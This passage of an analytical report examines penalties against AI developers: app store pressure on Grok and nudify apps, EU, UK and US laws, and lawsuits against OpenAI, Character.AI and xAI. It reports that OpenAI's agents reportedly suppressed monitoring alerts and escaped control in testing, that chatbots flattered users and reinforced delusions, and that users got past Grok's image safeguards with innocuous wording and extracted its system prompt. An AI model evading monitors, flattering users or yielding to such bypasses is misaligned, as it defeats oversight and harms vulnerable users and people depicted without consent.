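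X and Grok stayed in both stores, and Apple made no public comment. But it had been pressing the developers privately, as it told the senators in a letter on 30 January. NBC News obtained the letter in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* describe what happened:

1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines.
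2. It contacted the teams behind them and demanded a plan for better moderation.
3. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough".
4. The developers submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
5. After further changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

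MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* credits Apple with instigating the restrictions that xAI introduced that month. This probably gives Apple too much credit, since regulators in several countries were also pressing xAI at the time. The restrictions were incomplete. In April, NBC News found far fewer sexual images than in January but still documented dozens from the previous month, some made by users who had reworded their requests.

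Google's response is less clear. It kept both apps in its store, and iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* noted that Google had not published a reply to the senators. Google may have pressed xAI in private too, but no equivalent letter seems to have become public.

### The cost of secrecy

Apple's handling of Grok passes most of the five tests of graduation. Apple's ban on sexual material was well known, and violations were easy to detect because users posted the images publicly. Apple first demanded a plan, then threatened to remove Grok when xAI's fixes fell short, and relented when Grok improved.

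But the public didn't know about any of this for more than two months. Hidden penalties can't reassure developers who obey the rules. A developer that had spent money on safeguards could see only that Grok was still in the store, and might reasonably have concluded that Apple didn't care.

A secret penalty also stays out of any shared record. If Grok breaks the same rule again, Apple will know that it is a repeat offence. Until the letter came out, Google or a payment company would have had to treat a repeat offence as the first.

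A private warning can be sensible because it lets a company correct a mistake without public humiliation. The Japanese detectives also handled offences privately, but only small ones, and they acted on the village's behalf. Apple's reviewers, however, work for Apple, and sexual images of children are a serious offence.

Apple also discloses little about how it treats smaller developers. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), sent by Senator Ossoff's office in April, asked how many apps for undressing people in photographs Apple had found through its own checks and what it had done about them. Apple says that in 2025 it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals do not show how many cases involved AI or which offences brought which penalty.

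### Apps that undress people

The best counts of these "nudify" apps come from the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies. For its January 2026 report, *Broken Promises*, the group tested apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women and found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show the women naked or barely dressed. Together, the apps had been downloaded 705 million times.

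The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, examined the first ten results for search terms such as "nudify" and "face swap".

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing apps found in January | 47 | 55 |
| Apps removed after the January report | 28 | 31 |
| Apps tested in April | 46 | 49 |
| Of these, able to undress women | 18 | 20 |
| Apps removed after the April report | 15 | 7 |

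In January, both companies removed apps within days once somebody gave them a list, but they were much worse at finding such apps on their own. By April, about 40 per cent of the apps tested in each store could still make images that undressed women, and the stores' own search suggestions led users to more of them. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found a similar problem when they tested 155 face-swapping apps, 109 of which could make nude images of people without their consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*.

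Some developers deceive app store reviewers. A WIRED investigation quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026) found a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons. When someone opened one of the apps, a remote server controlled whether they saw the harmless version or the explicit one. Those shown the explicit version included people who had arrived through certain ads on Meta's platforms. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

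In its October guidelines, Apple threatens expulsion for this kind of deception. Tsai, a software developer, points out that Apple's rules already banned it, so stronger wording will not help much if reviewers can't see what an app will do after they approve it.

### Did xAI get gentler treatment?

heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* raises the suspicion that the stores go easy on large companies. The January cases give it some support. Apple removed 28 small apps soon after hearing about them, and ForkLog reports that it restored two after their developers had fixed the problems. Grok stayed in the store while xAI made its repairs, although it had produced such images on a much larger scale.

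However, Apple did warn other small developers first. There was also reason to hesitate over X, because millions of people use it for news and conversation. That reason is weaker for the separate Grok app, and many of the small apps also had harmless uses as general photo editors.

One small developer described a harsher experience in *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum. Apple sent the maker of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, a notice of pending termination on 25 January, five days before it wrote to the senators about Grok. Apple accused the developer of repeatedly breaking the guidelines to evade review. The developer said an internal check had found risky templates involving ideas such as a kiss or a hug. This is only the developer's account, and deceiving reviewers is a different offence from moderating badly. Without published decisions, outsiders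 cannot tell whether Apple treats similar cases alike.

Apple's rules apply to apps, not to the models behind them. The Grok app refused to undress women in uploaded photographs when the Tech Transparency Project tested it. But Uncensored AI, a small app that ran on xAI's technology, produced a topless image on request. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he had not known that Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings himself. Apple had made xAI fix its own app, but xAI was still selling other developers a model that could generate images prohibited by the same rule.

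### Conflicts of interest

Apple and Google earn money from the apps they police. They take up to 30 per cent of payments made inside an app, and the apps in the January report had brought in $117 million. Both stores also sell advertisements in their search results. When the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's store for "deepfake", the first result was an advertisement for an app that, when tested, put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. The sums are tiny for companies of this size, so the failures may be due more to carelessness than to greed.

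Competition between AI products creates a more serious conflict. Google makes Gemini, and Apple is promoting its Siri AI assistant. iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* reported that Apple was preparing a version of Siri that runs on Gemini. Both companies could gain if Grok were no longer in their stores.

Apple and Google also had reasons not to remove it. xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that their deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone shut out competitors, so Musk could have presented a removal as retaliation. Google invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2015, and SpaceX has since absorbed xAI. These conflicting interests do not show that either company acted in bad faith, but they make it harder to trust decisions that come without published reasons.

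### Appeals and ways round the store

Developers can appeal against Apple's decisions. In *Pending Termination Notice*, another forum post, a developer facing expulsion in June 2026 described asking Apple's App Review Board to reconsider. The developer admitted the problems, promised stricter checks and offered to withdraw the app. But with this board, Apple is reviewing its own decisions. European Union law gives developers more protection by requiring large platforms to explain their decisions and letting developers take disputes to an independent body, although that body's rulings are not binding.

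A woman whose picture somebody has altered with an AI app can report the app, but in most countries she has no right to appeal if the store leaves it up.

Developers can also reach people without a store. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers who dislike the rules that "there is always the open Internet", and Grok has a website. Even under an app store's heaviest penalty, a developer therefore loses only the extra business that the store brings. That loss could ruin a small app maker, but xAI could still have offered Grok on its website and inside X.

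### Payment firms and hosts

Other gatekeepers can act against websites as well as apps. The best-documented case is Civitai, a site where people share AI models that generate images. In December 2023, OctoML stopped supplying Civitai with computing power after 404 Media reported that the site had produced images that might count as child sexual abuse material. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. Its card processor left anyway because the site still allowed other sexual content.

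The payment companies got Civitai to change a rule after years of criticism had failed to. But they stopped serving the site even though it had partly complied, which gave other sites less reason to compromise. The ban also moved some of the problem to Hugging Face, a larger hosting site, where users soon uploaded thousands of the forbidden models.

In August 2025, US state attorneys general asked payment services, including Apple Pay and Google Pay, to stop serving businesses that make such images, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. More than a year later, WIRED found that people could still use both services to pay for explicit images in the disguised apps.

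## What penalties can regulators and courts impose, and which have they used?

Governments can impose heavier penalties than any app store or boycott can. They can fine a developer a share of its worldwide revenue, order it to change a product, and sometimes take the product off the market. By early December 2026, they had rarely used these powers against AI developers over the values they build into their systems. Some of the laws had not yet taken effect, and many of the biggest lawsuits had begun only that autumn.

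### Maximum penalties

In this table, turnover means a company's worldwide annual revenue. Where a law gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher one applies.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Treatment of repeat offences | What it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No set increase | Paperwork, and severe risks from the most powerful models |
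| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No set increase | Harmful manipulation, sexual deepfakes and other banned uses |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | Regulator must consider repetition | Illegal content, and risks to children, health, rights and elections |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of turnover | Regulator's guidelines consider past breaches | Illegal content and children |
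| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No set increase | Paperwork on catastrophic risks |
| California SB 243 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Each violation adds to the total | Companion chatbots, mainly suicide and children |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Maximum triples after the first violation | Paperwork on catastrophic risks |
| New York chatbot law for minors | $25,000 per violation | Each violation adds to the total | Flattery, emotional appeals and other values |
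| Japan's AI law | None | None | Official guidance |

A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, $1.2 billion under the Digital Services Act and $2 billion under the Online Safety Act. Under SB 53, it could be fined at most $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of its revenue.

American legislators had considered larger sums. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

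The RAISE Act is the only law in the table that sets a higher maximum for repeat offences. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), a developer can pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes reports that Governor Kathy Hochul preferred a flat $1 million. The Dutch common of Raalterwoold also tripled its fine for a second offence in 1806.

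These penalties take effect on 1 January 2027. Presumably only violations of New York's own law count as prior violations, so a developer that California had already fined would still be a first offender in New York.

### Which laws reach values?

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act makes the largest developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits catastrophic risks to disasters involving weapons, crimes such as cyberattacks that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A developer could therefore comply fully while selling a chatbot that praises users' bad ideas.

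The UK's Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and material that harms children. As passed in 2023, it covered chatbots only if they searched the web, let users share content with one another, or produced pornography. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the rules on illegal content to the chatbots the Act had left out. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages on its site for undressing people in photographs.

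The EU's AI Act mostly requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks, like the ones behind chatbots) to produce documents. These include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, which brings the rules closer to covering the values built into models.

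The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that deliberately exploited a lonely person's trust and led them into serious harm, but it probably doesn't cover one that only flatters its users.

A newer ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. EU legislators added it to the Act in July, in an amendment that also delayed duties for high-risk uses until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Hardly anyone defends making sexual images of people without their consent, so regulators enforcing this ban will face fewer arguments about whose values should prevail.

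New York's law on chatbot features for minors applies most directly to the values built into AI systems. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits companies from offering minors features that include flattery, statements framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, emotional appeals, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and that companies also may not offer these features to anyone whose age they haven't checked. According to the bill's text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

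The $25,000 penalty applies to each violation, but the law doesn't say whether violations are counted by child, conversation or reply. Forty violations would cost as much as the maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53. If a court counted every flattering conversation as a violation, the company behind a popular chatbot could owe billions.

The law doesn't define flattery either. If a chatbot tells a child her essay is excellent, that may be flattery or an accurate judgment. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold or keep children out altogether. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version that would have let users sue for punitive damages, which it said would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". It also argued that the state should first see how its existing law on AI companions worked. Legislators left enforcement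 to the attorney general but kept the ban on flattery. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

California's SB 243 covers only companion chatbots. Since January 2026 it has required the companies that run them to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Japan's AI law of 2025, by contrast, lets the government investigate problems and advise companies but not fine them. The government relies on companies' willingness to cooperate and their fear of bad publicity.

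### How European cases proceed

The AI Act's procedure for general-purpose models resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It can then demand documents and test the model itself. If it finds a problem, the Commission can ask for changes or accept a binding commitment to make them. It can also impose a fine or, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn from the market. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

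The Commission gained most of these powers on 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model in the next four months, which is unsurprising because many steps must come before a fine. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

The Commission has had longer to use the Digital Services Act, and it has enforced that law in steps. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2025) records that the Commission sent the online retailer Shein a third request for information in November 2025 and opened formal proceedings in February 2026. On 5 December 2025 it accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency. The same day it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified.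 X also had to propose corrections by set deadlines or face further payments.

Those decisions concerned advertising, website design and researchers' access to data, although the Commission has since opened a case over Grok. ChatGPT came under the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026. AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that the Commission classified it as a search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI then had four months to comply with the rules, which require it to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to children, users' mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

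These duties could cover flattery and political slant, which the AI Act mostly doesn't. But the Digital Services Act requires a company to manage risks, not to give particular answers, so OpenAI could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions even if some users came to harm.

### Italy's orders and fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted years before these laws applied to chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was worried about Replika's effect on children and emotionally vulnerable people, and Luka had no real way to check users' ages. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, and no court appears to have overturned the fine.

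The Garante also issued a temporary order against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. OpenAI brought it back about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy during the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

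OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the temporary order, but three years later it owed nothing. Both cases rested mostly on personal data grounds, so the Garante could object much more easily to how Luka handled a lonely user's information than to what Replika said to him.

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 without a fine, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

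### The complaints under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the small watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. This was the first prominent allegation that a company had broken the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but released it without those safeguards.

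OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which this one could not do. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before releasing the model. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations. OpenAI had published a new framework in May, promising to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had tested two of the models under an older framework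 that did not cover loss of control.

This complaint looks stronger than the first because anyone can check whether a published report contains a risk tier. It also comes close to value conduct, since a tier for harmful manipulation would show the public how OpenAI rated its model's ability to manipulate people. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had pointed out that the law demands little of developers: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

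### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

California took OpenAI to court in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The case is about security more than values, but it shows how quickly American officials can move when they think an incident is serious.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general warned the company in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and that its conduct required an immediate response. California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

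California Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims include public nuisance and unfair competition, and the state says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

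Neither Barmann nor Boone mentions SB 53. The older laws may be more useful to Bonta, since a court order and the loss of profits could hurt OpenAI much more than a $1 million fine.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. The objection has some merit, because Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that looked less hard for such behaviour, or did not report it, would have given him less evidence. Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the true extent of its violations. A court could address both points by ordering changes while reducing any payment for the incidents that OpenAI reported itself.

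### States sue over what ChatGPT says

Other states have sued OpenAI over how ChatGPT treats its users. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the state accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of ignoring safety warnings and hiding the product's dangers. Florida's attorney general has also asked for a law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

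Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. The suits treat flattery as part of a deceptive product. If courts agree, ordinary consumer law will cover this kind of behaviour better than most AI-specific laws do.

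Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI says it has built in age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the eight states coordinated their suits. They share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, but each state sued separately. The suits followed a recent success for state attorneys general, an August settlement with Meta over child safety that *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) put at $18 billion. A settlement that large could make a lawsuit a credible threat to other companies.

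Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026) reported that Texas accuses them of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and wants to bar minors from the service. By mid-November at least eleven states, including California, were suing OpenAI. One court could order sensible safeguards while another orders different ones, or none.

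Federal officials were still gathering information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports of a wider investigation at the start of October 2026. CBS News reported that the agency confirmed later that month that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Subpoenas help the agency determine whether a company has broken the law, but they are not penalties.

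### The fall of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented friends. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and investors later valued it at more than $1 billion.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot, took her own life in November 2023. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Two Texas families sued that December. One family said a chatbot had told their teenage son that it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time. Juliana's parents sued in September 2025.

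Character.AI argued that free speech law protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at this early stage and let most of Garcia's lawsuit continue. The ruling made the company much more likely to have to hand over internal documents and face a jury.

The company changed its product in stages:

- **October 2024.** It announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, along with other protections for minors.
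- **December 2024.** It described a separate, more restricted model for teenagers and promised controls for parents.
- **November 2025.** It stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

Each change came soon after a lawsuit or an official inquiry, so legal pressure very probably contributed. Press coverage and a US Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors also pushed the company toward these changes.

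Character.AI and Google settled several of the families' lawsuits in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The companies did not disclose the terms. Also in January, Kentucky sued Character.AI over its earlier conduct, although the company had already closed open-ended chat to minors.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company planned to sell its users' chat histories along with the business, and forty-two attorneys general asked the court to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reported that 2.1 million minors' accounts were involved. In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. When it announced the sale, Character.AI said that the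 service would continue and that the buyer would get adults' data but not minors' data.

### Did the lawsuits ruin it?

The lawsuits could explain Character.AI's collapse, which came after them, but there are other plausible explanations. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired the company's founders and some of its staff in a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI then largely stopped building its own models. Meanwhile, ChatGPT and other general chatbots got better at the kind of conversation that had made Character.AI popular.

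The company must have lost some users when it closed open-ended chat to minors, but it said in 2025 that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The cost of the settlements is unknown. Legal bills and the prospect of further claims probably made the company harder to finance, so the lawsuits may well have hastened its failure, but the public evidence doesn't show they were the main cause.

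Even if they were, nobody decided that bankruptcy was the right penalty. A regulator at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid revokes a licence because lesser penalties have failed, but Character.AI ran out of money after accepting the main change its critics wanted. The chatbots survived under a new owner. American bankruptcy law usually lets a buyer take over a business free of most claims about its past, so the new owner may count as a first offender if the chatbots harm someone again.

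### Families' lawsuits as penalties

Private lawsuits have some advantages over official action. A family can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and its lawyers can demand internal documents. Private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits against OpenAI by October 2026. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of Adam Raine sued over his death.

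Damages normally rise with the harm the defendant caused, which is one feature of a graduated sanction. They work poorly when harm is widely spread. A chatbot that slightly worsens the judgement of ten million people may do more damage than one that contributes to a single death, but few of the ten million could prove a loss worth suing over. Copyright owners are better placed because they can identify each work a developer copied. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books, many times the fines Italy imposed on Luka and OpenAI.

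American juries can also award punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that judges reviewing these awards should consider whether the misconduct was repeated or isolated. Courts could therefore punish repeat offenders more severely, but only in cases that reach a verdict. When a company settles privately, the next court learns little about what it did or paid.

### Do legal penalties rise by degrees?

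Legal action against AI developers usually starts with mild steps, such as letters from attorneys general or information requests from the European Commission. Officials also raise the pressure within a single case, as California did over the Hugging Face attack. They much more rarely impose a heavier penalty because of an earlier one. Italy's fine against Luka did not increase OpenAI's fine, and the eight states that sued in October were not escalating Florida's case. Each authority has its own laws and largely keeps its own record.

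The rules also vary in clarity. New York has told companies that they may not flatter children, but most of the state lawsuits rely on general bans on deception that courts have rarely applied to a chatbot's personality. OpenAI could reasonably say that it didn't know what was prohibited. That argument is weaker if the company hid its own staff's warnings, as Florida alleges.

Officials still tend to investigate only after a newspaper, a bereaved family or the company itself has made a problem public.

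Some laws let companies fix a violation before they are penalized. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits AI systems that deliberately encourage self-harm or crime. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company that doesn't fix it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, and one whose violation can't be fixed faces up to $200,000. This is closer to a system of graduated sanctions than anything in SB 53.

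Defenders of the present system can fairly answer that it is too early to expect many fines. Investigations are slow because companies have a right to see the evidence and reply to it. The Commission fined X two years after opening its case. Regulators can also lose in court, as happened when a court in Rome annulled the fine against OpenAI. On this view, settlements and binding commitments are intermediate sanctions, and counting only fines leaves out most of what regulators achieve.

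This defence works well for public commitments such as TikTok's and DeepSeek's, because other regulators can read them and a company that breaks one has no excuse. It works less well for the confidential settlements in the Character.AI cases, which compensated some families and may have frightened other developers but produced no public finding that a later penalty could build on.

Slow procedures also work poorly for products that change every few months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind many of the complaints about flattery, eight months before the eight states sued. Temporary orders can help. The Garante used one to get ChatGPT changed within a month and left the fine for later. But a temporary order may stop a useful service on evidence that later turns out to be weak. The Garante limited that risk by telling OpenAI what to change and lifting the order once OpenAI had made the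 changes.

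## Did the penalties rise with each Grok incident?

xAI's record is a good test of whether penalties rise when a developer offends repeatedly, because its chatbot, Grok, caused four widely reported scandals in less than a year. Grok also answers people publicly on X, so outsiders could see much of what it did. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Three scandals in 2025

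In February 2025, users got Grok to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee hired from OpenAI who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI deleted the instruction and was ridiculed, but it faced no penalty.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised to review future changes and have staff monitor Grok around the clock, and began publishing Grok's prompts. No regulator appears to have taken formal action.

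If both explanations were accurate, xAI made the same mistake twice. The February incident had already shown that one employee could rewrite Grok's instructions unchecked, which was a good reason to treat the May incident as more serious.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later, explaining that for 16 hours an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Grok's prompt had also contained a new line encouraging politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line, which outsiders could see only because the company had started publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident.

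A Turkish court imposed the first formal penalty the next day, blocking about 50 of Grok's posts for insulting religious values, President Erdoğan or the founder of the Turkish republic. The penalty had little to do with antisemitism. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission for insulting Polish politicians. In September the Commission sent X questions about the antisemitic posts.

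On 14 July, six days after the posts, the US defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same limit, and officials had presumably been preparing all four for some time, but the scandal did not stop them from awarding xAI's. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government, reportedly dropped a planned deal with xAI because of the posts, then signed one in September.

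### How Grok came to undress strangers

404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs on X. xAI then made such images easier to produce. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how a new image model, introduced in July 2025, became better at preserving a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted.

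Users were soon asking Grok to put strangers in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some bypassed its safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "floss". When someone made the request in a public thread, Grok posted the image there, where anyone could see it, including the woman in the picture.

xAI and X told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. That day Grok's account apologised for an image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 9 January 2026, X stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who did not pay, although they could still make them elsewhere. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothes.

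Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, blames deliberate choices by xAI, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). He alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users. He also cites as evidence Grok's instructions, which xAI had published to restore trust. They told Grok to "assume good intent" and that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

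### How monitors counted the images

Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to get it to put women in bikinis. Grok fully complied at least 21 times. The sample was small, but it distinguished what users asked for from what Grok did, which a count of finished images can't do.

AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 per cent, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. On 13 and 14 January, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing was down to nearly 10 per cent. X's first restriction was in force by then and may well have helped.

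The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had sued in 2023. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It judged about 65 per cent of them to be sexualised and identified 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaling up gives these totals:

- 65% × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images
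- (101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

The second estimate rests on only 101 images, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. The group also counted all sexualised images, including any that people had made of themselves or with the subject's consent, so 3 million overestimates the number of violations.

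Another researcher counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January, while the center's total of 3 million averages roughly 11,400 an hour over eleven days. Press reports cited by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada put the total at 1.8 million. The counts used different definitions and dates, but the scale of the abuse was enormous by all of them.

These figures mostly leave out what people made privately. Others can see images from Grok's separate app and website only if the user shares a link. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from the app and website and found that nearly 10 per cent appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. Those items were not a random sample, so the percentage may be different for the rest.

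The companies could give the commissioner little better information. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its own app. Without that count, xAI will struggle to show that it has reduced them.

### Three countries block Grok

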